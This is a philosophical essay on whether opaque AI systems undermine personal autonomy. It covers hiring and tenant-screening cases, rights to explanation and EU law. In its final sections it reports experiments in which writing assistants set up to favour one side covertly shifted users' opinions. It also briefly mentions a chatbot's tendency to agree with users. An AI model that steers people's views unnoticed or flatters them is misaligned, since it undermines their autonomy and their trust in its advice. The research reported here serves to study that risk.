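# AI opacity, personal autonomy and how well people can report their own reasoning

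## The autonomy argument and the terms it uses

Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to direct their life by their own reasons, values and plans. An AI system is opaque to a person to the degree that the person cannot understand what causes its outputs. Some philosophers argue that depending on opaque systems undermines autonomy. Others answer that human judgement is opaque too, often even to the person doing the judging, and that people still direct their own lives.

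A decision subject is a person about whom someone else, or a machine, makes a decision. In one invented case, a woman applies for an office job with an employer who runs every application through a scoring program, and she is turned down without being given a reason. A user is a person who consults an AI system and acts on its answer. In a second invented case, a nurse who is tired of his night shifts asks a chatbot whether to retrain as an accountant, gets a confident yes with a page of supporting considerations, and enrols on a course.

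She did not choose the program, cannot overrule it, and does not know what to do differently next time. He can ignore the advice, ask a friend, or rephrase the question. His difficulty is less visible because the choice feels like his own. It may be, but he cannot tell whether the recommendation came from the facts he typed in, the way he happened to phrase them, or the model's general tendency to agree with people.

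Opacity in this sense is relative to a person. A program may be opaque to the applicant but fairly clear to the engineer who maintains it. Opacity also comes in degrees. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) defines it in terms of a person's grasp of causal explanations, and notes that someone may know a few of the factors behind an outcome but not the rest.

### Where opacity comes from

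Chatbots and many scoring programs are neural networks. A neural network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers (the parameters), adds up the results and repeats this arithmetic through many layers. The parameters are set during training by an automatic procedure, not by a programmer, which adjusts them little by little to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that general-purpose models have billions or trillions of parameters and represent information across many units, so researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

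An engineer with full access can print every one of those numbers and still not understand why the model made its decision. Vaassen imagines a rejected applicant who learns that her application activated one numbered node, which activated a second and inhibited a third. The explanation is true but useless to her. Searching the code wouldn't help much either, since a hiring model can give weight to reference letters without any line of code that mentions them.

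The size of the computation is only one source of opacity, though. Vaassen separates it from two others, secrecy and lack of expertise.

Companies can keep a system's workings secret whether or not it uses a neural network. *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes CrimSAFE, a product that American landlords use to screen tenants. Its report shows whether the search found disqualifying criminal records, but not which records, how old they are or how the cases ended. The company doesn't give those details to the landlord or the would-be tenant. Developers of general-purpose models also usually limit what they disclose about their training data. Bengio and colleagues grant that some of the developers' reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and security, are legitimate.

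Lack of expertise is a different obstacle. The information is available, but the person who needs it cannot understand it. A company could give the applicant its full technical documentation without improving her understanding.

Anyone judging a particular case must distinguish these sources because they have different remedies. A company can end secrecy by disclosing. A plain-language account, or an adviser who understands the system, can make up for missing expertise. Neither remedy helps when the computation is too large for anyone to follow, which requires research or a simpler system. The sources also differ in moral weight, because someone who keeps a secret is withholding something from the applicant, which isn't true when nobody has an explanation to give. The nurse faces all three problems. The developer publishes little about how it built the chatbot, he could not follow the technical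 material if he had it, and the developer's own engineers often cannot say why the model produced that answer.

### What autonomy requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into two groups. Competency conditions cover capacities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions concern whether a person's desires and values are really their own. Philosophers disagree mostly about authenticity, and their accounts differ in how much a person has to know.

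**Endorsement.** Harry Frankfurt held that autonomy consists in a relation between a person's desires. People want things, and they also want some of their desires, but not others, to move them to act. An addict who takes a drug while wishing that the craving did not move her fails to govern herself. Gerald Dworkin's *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) likewise held that a person is autonomous only when he identifies with the influences that motivate him, and that this identification must meet certain procedural constraints. On this approach the nurse needs to know what is moving him, such as a wish for regular hours and the chatbot's encouragement, but he need not know how the chatbot works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that on strict versions of the approach, a person's attitudes toward their own desires need not be especially rational or well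 informed, and their origin is irrelevant.

**History.** In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman argued that because nobody is self-made, an account of autonomy has to consider how a person came by her desires. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out Christman's conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be explained by anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational. The test is partly hypothetical, so the nurse need not have traced the history of his new ambition. But there has to be a fact about how he would react if he did, and part of that history now runs through a computation that nobody can follow. He could attend to the conversation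 but not to what produced the chatbot's replies.

**Planning.** For Michael Bratman, people govern themselves when their actions fit their longer-term plans and policies, which connect their present decisions to their later lives. On a strict reading, the applicant needs to know only her own plans and whether her present motives fit them. She needs to know more to carry out a plan. For example, if she plans to work in an office within two years, she has to know roughly what gets people hired.

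**Options and independence.** Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom*, made autonomy depend partly on a person's circumstances. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list his three conditions: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which includes freedom from coercion and manipulation. Knowledge affects the last two, although none of the three is itself a condition of knowledge. The applicant cannot take up an option that she does not know she has. The nurse cannot easily guard against manipulation if he cannot find out whether someone designed the chatbot to steer people towards particular courses.

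Strict endorsement views therefore give the autonomy argument little support, Christman's account gives it more, and accounts that count a person's ability to carry out plans give it the most. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether a person's desires are independent and authentic, from freedom, which concerns whether she can act on them. By that standard, an unexplained refusal reduces the applicant's freedom but not her autonomy. Vaassen, who defines autonomy as the ability to shape one's life according to one's plans and desires, leaves a detailed comparison with other accounts for another occasion. He does point to a growing literature that ties self-determination to long-term control over one's life. He also quotes Christman's remark that a person misled by a manipulator is not autonomous if she finds it unacceptable to have formed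 her beliefs in that way. This quotation supports him less than he suggests, because the applicant was denied an explanation rather than deceived. The appeal to long-term control supports him better, and it fits the ordinary idea of directing one's own life.

A further group of accounts ties ignorance to autonomy more directly, holding that people govern themselves only if they can recognise and respond to the reasons they actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the rationale that someone who authorises an action while seriously mistaken about what it amounts to has, in a sense, not authorised what she is really doing. Suppose the nurse enrols because he wrongly believes that the course leads to an accountancy licence. He chose to qualify as an accountant, but he is actually spending a year on a course that will not qualify him.

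### Causes, reasons and reports

When the applicant asks why the employer turned her down, she might be asking for any of three things.

A cause of the decision is a factor that made a difference to it. Her references were a cause if changing them, and nothing else, would have changed the result or its probability. A reason is a consideration that counts for or against a decision, and a decider acts on a reason when it motivates the decision. For example, a committee might reject someone because it wants an experienced colleague and believes she lacks experience. A verbal report is what a decider says about how it reached the decision.

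In the best case, all of these match. The committee turned her down for lack of experience, her lack of experience made the difference, and the letter mentions it. But they can also differ, as in Vaassen's example of a committee with an implicit racial bias. It may systematically mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names, although no member believes that such names matter or aims to exclude anyone. The name then helps cause the rejection without being anyone's reason for it. The letter might cite weak references. If the references really were weak, the committee had a respectable reason to reject the candidate, but that reason played no part in the outcome.

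If the members know that the letter is false, they are lying, and if they believe it, they are confabulating, which means sincerely giving a false account of their own reasons. Either way, the letter is not a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches the factors that produced the result. In practice, this unfaithfulness harms the applicant most, because she will spend the next year improving her references.

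The gap can be wider with AI systems. Many philosophers doubt that current systems have beliefs and aims, and if they are right, the scoring program had causes for its output but no reasons of its own. A chatbot, however, produces fluent text in the form of reasons. The nurse received a page of considerations in favour of accountancy. They may be good, and he can check some of them himself, but he cannot tell from reading them whether they had anything to do with the model's arriving at yes.

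### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the autonomy argument runs as follows:

1. To direct her own life, a person must be able to form important aims and act on them with some grasp of the things that bear heavily on them.
2. When a system makes an important decision about a person, or shapes an important decision of her own, the causes of its outputs are among those things.
3. If the system is opaque to her, she does not grasp those causes, or grasps too few of them.
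4. Therefore being subject to an opaque system, or relying on one, undermines her autonomy, and does so more as the system is more opaque and the decision more important.

As Vaassen insists, the argument does not depend on the system being wrong or biased. A hiring program could be reliable, fair and open to appeal and still leave applicants with no idea how to prepare. The premises do not cover trivial uses, such as an opaque spelling checker, because these do not heavily affect anyone's aims.

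The third premise follows from the definition of opacity, so the dispute is about the other two. The second is fairly easy to defend in the case of decision subjects. People prepare for important decisions about them, for example by studying for the right degree or driving carefully to keep their insurance premiums down. They can do this only if they know roughly which factors count. Rubel and colleagues add a reason that does not depend on preparation. They recognise both practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, and cognitive agency, the ability to understand the important facets of one's life and decide what to think of them. Someone who can no longer do anything about a refusal may still have a claim to know what happened to her. They treat such claims as defeasible, meaning that other considerations can outweigh them.

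That defence needs further argument before it applies to users. The nurse wants to know whether to follow the chatbot's output, not how to influence it. It might be enough for him to know how often such advice turns out well, just as a patient can sensibly take a pill without being able to explain how it works. The second premise holds for him only if he needs something that a track record cannot provide, such as assurance that the advice was based on what he cares about rather than on what people in his position usually care about.

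### Two comparisons with people

The best-known reply to the autonomy argument is that human decision-making is just as opaque as AI, so opacity gives no special reason to object to AI. This equal opacity argument has two forms, which challenge different parts of the autonomy argument.

One form is about other people. Zerilli and colleagues, whose 2019 paper Vaassen discusses, argue that the workings of human decision-makers and bureaucracies can be as complex and mysterious as those of any algorithm. Litigants accept judges' rulings without knowing how a judge's brain works, and a hiring committee explains its decision in a sentence or two about references and experience. If the nurse had asked an older colleague for advice, he would also have had no access to whatever went on in her head before she told him to go for it.

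This form of the objection need not deny any premise. The objection is that the argument proves too much, since it would count against committees and mentors as well as software. A defender can accept this consequence, as Vaassen does, and reply that a human committee that hides its criteria threatens applicants' autonomy in the same way, so there is no double standard. Alternatively, a defender can look for a relevant difference between people and software. Rubel and colleagues suggest that people are well adapted to understanding other people and may have no comparable rules of thumb for algorithms.

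The other form disputes the first premise on the grounds that each of us is opaque to ourselves. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, concedes that accounts built on self-reflection appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. People who reflect on a desire and endorse it may be rationalising. If autonomy required people to understand everything that shapes their choices, hardly anyone would have it. That is a problem for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible and independent person, which any plausible account must grant to most adults. One could instead treat autonomy as an ideal that few people reach, but then the charge against opaque AI would only be that it keeps people from an ideal most of them already fell short of.

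The strength of this point depends partly on how badly people report their own reasons, which psychologists have tested by experiment. It also depends on whose autonomy is in question. Self-opacity bears directly on the nurse, who may not know why he found the chatbot's answer so persuasive and might not have known why he trusted his colleague's either. It is a much weaker answer to the applicant, who still has to decide what to put in her next application, however poorly she understands her own motives.

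## When an opaque system decides about a person

The applicant has to decide what to do before she applies for another job, but nobody has told her what counted against her. Vaassen bases his version of the autonomy argument on this problem, starting from an account of what it takes to explain an outcome.

### From causes to control

Vaassen tests whether a factor is a cause by changing it and nothing else, a method he takes from the philosopher James Woodward. For example, the employer's program could score the same application twice, with only the references made stronger the second time. If the applicant's chances rise, her original references help to explain the refusal, but if her chances stay the same, they don't, even if they were poor.

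To distinguish a cause from a correlation, we have to change one factor while leaving the other causes alone. Suppose the program rejects most applicants from one district. It may count their long commutes against them, or they may have fewer qualifications. Moving closer would help an applicant only if the program uses the commute itself.

The test does not require knowledge of how the system works internally. Someone who knows that turning a knob makes a radio louder can understand why the volume changed without understanding the circuit. The explanation can also come before the decision. If a school-leaver asks which factors would affect an application she might make in five years, Vaassen counts the answer as a causal explanation too.

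According to this argument, a person could learn from causal explanations of a system's outcomes what to change to get a different outcome, and what to expect if she changes nothing. If the system is opaque to her, she cannot grasp those explanations, so she does not know how to influence the outcome. If the outcome is a job, a college place or a very high insurance premium, she also cannot prepare for it properly, and she loses some of her ability to shape her life according to her plans.

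Vaassen's complaint differs from others about opacity because he holds that, by definition, people don't know how to influence a system that is opaque to them. Opacity also makes bias harder to find, for example, but engineers could in principle remove the bias from a system and leave it opaque. If applicants knew how to affect the system's results, it would no longer be opaque to them in Vaassen's sense.

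A cause that fits the definition may not be useful to know, though. A program might mark people down for something they cannot change, such as their age. Learning this would not help an older applicant get the job, but she could stop applying or sue. Other causes are too slight or too narrow to matter. Vaassen imagines that a Twitter handle without numerals raises the chances of one small group of candidates by 0.02 per cent. He argues that people need to know the robust patterns, such as a rule that almost nobody gets the job without a degree.

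### A hiring system with nothing else wrong

Vaassen's main example leaves no complaint about an opaque system except its opacity. All applications for government jobs go through a program called GOV-1, which needs only an accurately completed questionnaire, but it is unclear how the program weighs the answers. Careful analysis has shown that no team of people, rival program or combination of the two would choose better candidates. Rejected applicants can have their applications reconsidered by a non-AI procedure, the government takes responsibility for any mistakes, and the public trusts the system.

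A student who hopes to work for the government therefore does not know what to study or practise. An exchange programme might help her more than high grades, or she might have done better to keep her role in the student union than to take an extra mathematics course. Common sense may mislead her, because an opaque system can pick up patterns that people would dismiss as irrelevant. She also cannot weigh a government career against raising a family, seeing her friends or learning the sitar, because she does not know what she would have to give up to qualify.

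The difficulty of weighing one goal against another is the strongest part of the example, because it remains even if she gets the job. She may have given up the sitar for grades that made no difference. Vaassen adds that opacity reduces her responsibility for the result, since it weakens the fairly reliable connection between intention and outcome that responsibility requires. If her parents blamed her for preparing badly, they would be blaming her for not knowing something she had no way to find out.

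A critic could answer that she does know how to improve her chances, because GOV-1 reliably picks people who will do the job well and she can try to become one of them. This reply has some merit, and it suggests that accuracy matters more to autonomy than the example implies. But she still has to find out what makes a good official, and GOV-1 may have learned things about this that no careers adviser knows. It may also rely on outward signs of ability that she could lack even if she has the ability.

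### Informed self-advocacy

The student does not know how the program scores people, and she may not know what makes people good at the work. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that powerful institutions owe people some of both kinds of knowledge. Vredenburgh bases this on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People subject to an institution need to be able to make their interests known to those who set its rules, adjust their conduct to the rules, and challenge mistakes and unfair treatment.

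One of her examples comes from Washington, D.C., which set out to improve its schools in 2009. The city introduced IMPACT, a complex and proprietary model for evaluating teachers, and used its scores to help decide whom to dismiss. Teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Without an explanation, they could not work out what to do differently or tell whether the model had made a mistake.

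Rights burden the people who have to respect them, so Vredenburgh accepts a right only if it protects an important and widespread interest, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a tolerable burden. She limits the right to explanation to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, whether public or private. In her view, such institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can follow their rules and correct their errors.

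The right she defends covers causal and normative explanations. A causal explanation states the relevant rule and what generally enables people to satisfy it. For example, a bank might tell applicants that it scores them on their debts relative to their income, and explain what usually helps people repay. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for having or applying it.

Kyle Behm's case shows why people need to know the reasons for a rule as well as the rule itself. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same evidence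 and no lawyer in the family would not have complained, because they could not have seen what was objectionable about the test without knowing why the employers thought it relevant.

Her causal explanations give general facts about what leads people to repay loans or succeed in a job, while Vaassen wants explanations of what changes the system's output. General facts are harder to exploit. In one of Vaassen's examples, word gets out that GOV-1 rewards membership of a debating club. Students then join to improve their chances, and membership stops being a good sign of the skills that debating used to develop. Students who knew what makes officials good at their work would develop those skills instead. But a student who did so could still lose out if GOV-1 measured the skills badly, and then only information about the system itself would help.

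Explanations also have to be simple enough to use but not so simple that they are false, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers give a high-level account of the rules and that people have free access to experts who help them apply it. Caseworkers used to give this help in Indiana's welfare system. When the state automated eligibility decisions in a pilot programme, people received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which document or signature was missing.

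### When there is nothing left to do

An explanation can come too late to be useful. Rubel and colleagues discuss Carmen Arroyo, whose son Mikhail had an accident in 2015 that left him unable to walk, speak or look after himself. She wanted him to move into her apartment, and the building's manager screened him with CrimSAFE. The report indicated a disqualifying criminal record without describing it. The manager refused him, although he had never been convicted of a crime.

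Rubel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agency, and both support a claim to information about such decisions. Practical agency supports a person's claim when a system has restricted what she can do in a significant part of her life and the information would help her correct or mitigate the effects. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors or purports to judge things she is responsible for, such as crimes. It also extends to correcting false data. The Red Cross turned down an Arkansas woman for a job after a background-check company confused her with an Illinois woman of the same name who had faced a drugs charge. Another company that spread false information about her had a policy of never changing its records in response to a complaint.

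Cognitive agency supports a claim to information even when the person can no longer act. This claim usually requires less technical detail. To understand what had happened, Arroyo needed to know that an automated check led to the refusal and that it didn't take her son's condition into account. Thomas Hill argues that even a kind lie can be an affront to someone's autonomy, because it prevents her from understanding her situation. Rubel and colleagues extend this argument to withholding information.

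The extension is less secure than Hill's original point, because a liar interferes with what someone believes, while silence may leave her beliefs as they were. Silence does more damage when it follows an accusation. A mother who hears that her son has a disqualifying record, but cannot find out what it is, may start to doubt him or blame the wrong people. Her later choices will then rest on a false picture of her own life, even if she never gets another chance to contest the refusal.

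### Is there a right to an explanation?

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, agrees that decision subjects should get explanations, but on the grounds that they need them for their trust in the system to be warranted. In Cheon's view, the autonomy that explanations protect is that of the doctors, judges and managers who use the system, because without explanations they cannot judge when to overrule it. GOV-1 shows how this differs from Vaassen's position. If independent evidence showed that the system was fair and that the people running it took applicants' interests seriously, Cheon's reason for explaining it to the student would weaken, but Vaassen's would not, because she would still be unable to plan.

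In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right to a higher-level account of a whole automated system, and a right grounded in public reason, roughly the idea that institutions must justify themselves in terms all citizens could accept. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what its supporters want.

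Whether there is a better way depends on what the explanation is for. Comparing results across groups may do more to prevent biased hiring than thousands of individual letters. If the aim is to let people plan, one alternative is to open more routes to the same goal, which Vredenburgh accepts is sometimes better than advising people how to compete for scarce positions. She also thinks that detailed explanations of any one credit-scoring model matter less if banks have to use several. GOV-1 does so much damage partly because it controls every government job. If twenty ministries used different criteria, misjudging one ministry's criteria would harm the student much less.

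In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that people's reasons for wanting explanations call for something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. Vaassen asks for less than a full account, since investigators can look for robust links between inputs and results without examining the model's inner workings. He admits that these methods may mistake correlations for causes, and says researchers must test the methods case by case.

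Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. It is hard to know how common these cases are, because people who never learn why a landlord refused them cannot report that the reason was false. Rubel and colleagues say that many people turned down after automated screening never learn the reason. Someone can also reject a general right to explanation and still accept that an unexplained refusal takes away some of a person's autonomy.

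Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) challenge the argument from self-advocacy more directly. They hold that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it). They argue that in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover what matters rather than apply criteria settled beforehand, reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy, for people and AI systems alike.

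Such a conflict could arise for an editor who chooses novels for a publisher. She may recognise a good manuscript from a mixture of qualities she could not list. If she had to give every author reasons an outsider could check, she would either misreport what moved her or start choosing by checkable features, such as the author's past sales. The second would make her explanations accurate but her choices worse. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation. They think legality, fairness or trust can still justify detailed explanations in some cases.

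Choosing government employees is open-ended too, since nobody can write down in advance everything that makes a good official. Vaassen anticipates part of the problem, citing the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that experts who must justify themselves to outsiders may end up using only reasons that outsiders can follow. He also accepts that transparency is not worth pursuing at all costs. For open-ended decisions, he identifies a real loss but doesn't show that the institution ought to prevent it. The case for an explanation is much stronger when the criteria are settled beforehand, as they are for a driving licence or a welfare benefit, because officials can then explain a refusal without making worse decisions.

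Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, uses autonomy to defend some opaque systems. He accepts that opacity erodes autonomy in principle but argues that the lack of an explanation may sometimes be justified. He is responding to the view that leaving important decisions unexplained threatens people's autonomy and so attacks their dignity. Lara reinterprets the agential, justificatory and normative criteria behind that view, concludes that they allow some flexibility about transparency, and derives three principles for regulating opaque systems.

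One could defend an opaque system by counting the people it helps. Suppose a complex lending model correctly approves thousands of people whom a simpler, explainable model would refuse. They can now buy homes or start businesses, while the people it turns down learn less about what to change to get approved. Concern for autonomy then counts both for and against the complex model. A lender using this defence would need evidence that a simpler model refuses more people who would repay.

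### Rules, appeals and second opinions

Some institutions offer the people they decide about other protections instead of an explanation. An employer could publish its criteria before anyone applies, which would help the student more than an explanation of her refusal after years of preparation. But an institution can publish its rules without first explaining the system only if it already knows them. GOV-1's rules are hidden in what it has learned. Someone would have to discover how it weighs grades against experience before anyone could publish that, and stating it would itself explain the system.

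Publishing the rules can also favour people who are already well placed. Vaassen points out that if GOV-1 prefers graduates of expensive private universities, rich families will make the most use of that fact. Knowing a rule in advance also does not help someone when the institution has its facts wrong. Arroyo could have read a rule against tenants with criminal convictions and still had no idea why the manager refused her son, who had none.

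Sometimes, however, people can identify a mistake from the general rule alone. An Australian government program looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. It sent mistaken debt notices to seasonal workers, who earned little or nothing in the periods when they claimed. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case.

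A right of appeal protects a different part of autonomy from the ability to plan. GOV-1 already has one, but the student still cannot plan, because she can win an appeal without learning how to avoid the next refusal. Appeals also do little to correct errors when people do not know whether they have grounds to appeal. An institution could solve that problem by reviewing every refusal automatically, but people facing an unspecified accusation still cannot supply the evidence that would refute it, and the reviewer may not know what to look for.

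An appeal also depends on someone being willing to fix mistakes. Rubel and colleagues describe how Houston's school district scored its teachers with a system that calculated each teacher's score from data about all the teachers. The district admitted it would not correct faulty information, because a new analysis would be expensive and could change everyone's score.

A human second opinion can help people plan if it gives them another route to what they want. Vaassen does not say how the non-AI procedure in his example chooses candidates. If it is a panel with published criteria and the power to appoint people, the student can prepare for the panel and stop worrying about GOV-1. That gives her a reasonable basis for her plans, even though nobody has explained GOV-1. If the panel's criteria are just as obscure, or the panel nearly always defers to GOV-1, she is no better off.

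People who make the final decision can also give their own reasons. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin because it had drawn on a risk score from COMPAS, a proprietary program. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016, in substantial part because the lower court had given its own reasons for the sentence. Rubel and colleagues think this respected his cognitive agency, although he still had a claim to know whether COMPAS had used accurate data. Their conclusion is too generous if the score influenced the judge. The stated reasons might justify the sentence without accurately explaining it, and Loomis would then misunderstand why he had received it.

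The protection also depends on how much of the decision is left to people. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) opposes uses of AI that largely replace human decision-making and leave people only to check the outputs. It defends other uses of opaque systems, even in high-risk decisions, as long as people can still explain the decision.

### What European law gives a decision subject

European Union law now offers decision subjects more than it did when Vaassen wrote. The older rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 15 lets people find out what personal data an organisation holds about them, and Article 16 lets them correct it. If the organisation makes significant decisions by automated means alone, Article 15 also requires it to provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

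Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must provide safeguards. According to the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), these include at least human intervention, a chance for people to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision.

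Vaassen followed the legal scholars Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi in reading these rules narrowly. On their reading, people could learn that a system was in use and roughly how it worked, but had no right to an explanation of an individual decision. An organisation could avoid even this duty by giving a human a minor part in the process. The EU's Court of Justice has since made that harder. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

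A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. Ruling on the case on 27 February 2025, the Court held that Article 15 entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

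The ruling comes close to what Vaassen wanted. It rules out explanations that are true but useless to the recipient, and it encourages counterfactual explanations, which state how the input would have had to differ to change the output. However, Article 15 protects only people whose data an organisation is already processing. A student who has not yet applied for a government job could not use it to find out what GOV-1 rewards, although that is when the information would help her most.

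Article 86 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, education, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Vaassen, drawing on the legal scholar Melanie Fink, had criticised the draft Act for requiring transparency towards the organisations that use AI but little more than notification for the people affected.

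The applicant could invoke this right even if a recruiter had made the final choice, because the decision does not have to be fully automated. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. The proposal would postpone the rule that classifies systems as high-risk but not Article 86 itself, so it is doubtful whether anyone could rely on Article 86 in the meantime.

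The wording of Article 86 also allows explanations that do little for autonomy. An employer could describe the system's role and the main elements of a refusal without telling the applicant what would improve her chances. The explanation might also be inaccurate. Tech Policy Press warns that post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision, only approximate how a model reached its output and can create misplaced trust. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that rights to explanation are reassuring but misleading because legal and machine reasoning are too different. These criticisms apply mainly to complex models. An employer that scores applicants with a short published checklist can say exactly which answer led to a rejection.

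## When a person relies on an opaque system's advice

The nurse who asked a chatbot about accountancy can still do as he likes, including staying on the ward. If the chatbot's opacity reduces his autonomy, it does so earlier, while he is forming the beliefs and preferences he acts on. Unlike the rejected applicant, who knows that something has blocked her plans, he may never learn why his own plans changed.

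### Autonomy within one area of skill

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) examine how using AI to help make decisions affects domain-specific autonomy. This is a person's capacity to govern her own actions within one area of skill, such as diagnosing patients or managing investments, and she can lose it in that area without losing it elsewhere. Its two components are competence, the ability to make informed judgements in that area, and authenticity, which requires that the values she applies there be her own.

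Opacity threatens competence because users often cannot tell when a system is failing. A broken shovel is easy to spot, and a radiologist who notices a patient breathing during an MRI scan knows the image will be inaccurate. Neural networks rarely give such signals. They become less reliable when a case differs from their training data, but users seldom know what that data contained, and a network can give a badly wrong answer a high confidence rating. A user may therefore know how often the system is right overall without knowing which answers to doubt.

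Buijsman and colleagues connect this to metacognition, a person's ability to monitor her thinking. A doctor who feels unsure slows down and orders another test. If a system's fluent answer removes her doubt without correcting the error, she carries on confidently towards a result she did not want.

This argument has a gap, however. If the system is right 99 times in 100 and the doctor only 90, she would serve her patients better by following it every time, even though she could never tell when it was wrong. Whether she has lost any autonomy depends on whether autonomy requires her to catch individual errors herself or only to choose a reliable method.

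Competence can also fade. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. Buijsman and colleagues describe auditors who had worked mainly with support software and did worse at audit tasks than equally experienced peers. Other people may never acquire the skill. Students who reviewed each other's work with AI prompts gave concrete, relevant suggestions, but their comments became shorter and more generic when the researchers took the prompts away.

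Some of these losses are harmless. A programmer who relies on a coding assistant may become worse at writing code unaided, but Buijsman and colleagues see no problem if she and the assistant together produce better code than she used to. In their view, people often give up autonomy in a small task to gain more control over larger goals, as they did when they started using calculators for arithmetic. They worry much more about people losing control over their decisions and values. It also matters that the programmer can run her code to see whether it works, whereas the nurse cannot try both careers and compare them.

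### Values that change unnoticed

A person can act against her values while still holding them. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a manager who is committed to treating applicants fairly and uses AI to cut 250 applications to five or six. If the filter is biased, she has acted against that commitment without knowing it.

They are more concerned about cases where a person's values themselves change. They propose that such a change is authentic only if she could, in principle, become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. This is close to Christman's condition, which depends on whether she would have resisted the process if she had attended to it. They suspect that people who use AI systems repeatedly will absorb the systems' biases without noticing, and that these small changes will accumulate. The harm would be hard to repair, since a person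 normally uses her values to decide what needs repairing.

But people also pick up values from parents and colleagues without noticing, and few philosophers would call all of those values inauthentic. The words "in principle" let the condition allow for this, but they also weaken the argument. Even if an experiment shows that people did not notice a change in their views, they might still have been able to notice it. A change in someone's opinion about one policy also does not amount to a change in their values. The experiments so far give good evidence that AI systems can shift people's opinions and choices without their noticing, but very little evidence about what happens over years.

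### Experiments on unnoticed influence

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. According to Buijsman and colleagues, only 10 per cent of participants detected the bias when the assistant agreed with their existing opinion, and 30 per cent when it didn't.

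Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes the results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, people wrote about standardised testing in schools while an autocomplete tool offered them phrases in favour of it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the tool's position than those of people who wrote without it. Even the 30 per cent or so who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the result.

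The second experiment is better evidence of change, because the researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier. People who wrote about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking moved towards the tool's position, while the control group did not. Most participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and denied that the tool had influenced them. The researchers measured opinions only in the short term and did not identify the mechanism. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on logs of 1,291 writing sessions, suggests a possible mechanism. Writers who receive suggestions as they type stop searching their memories for ideas and start evaluating and elaborating on the AI's.

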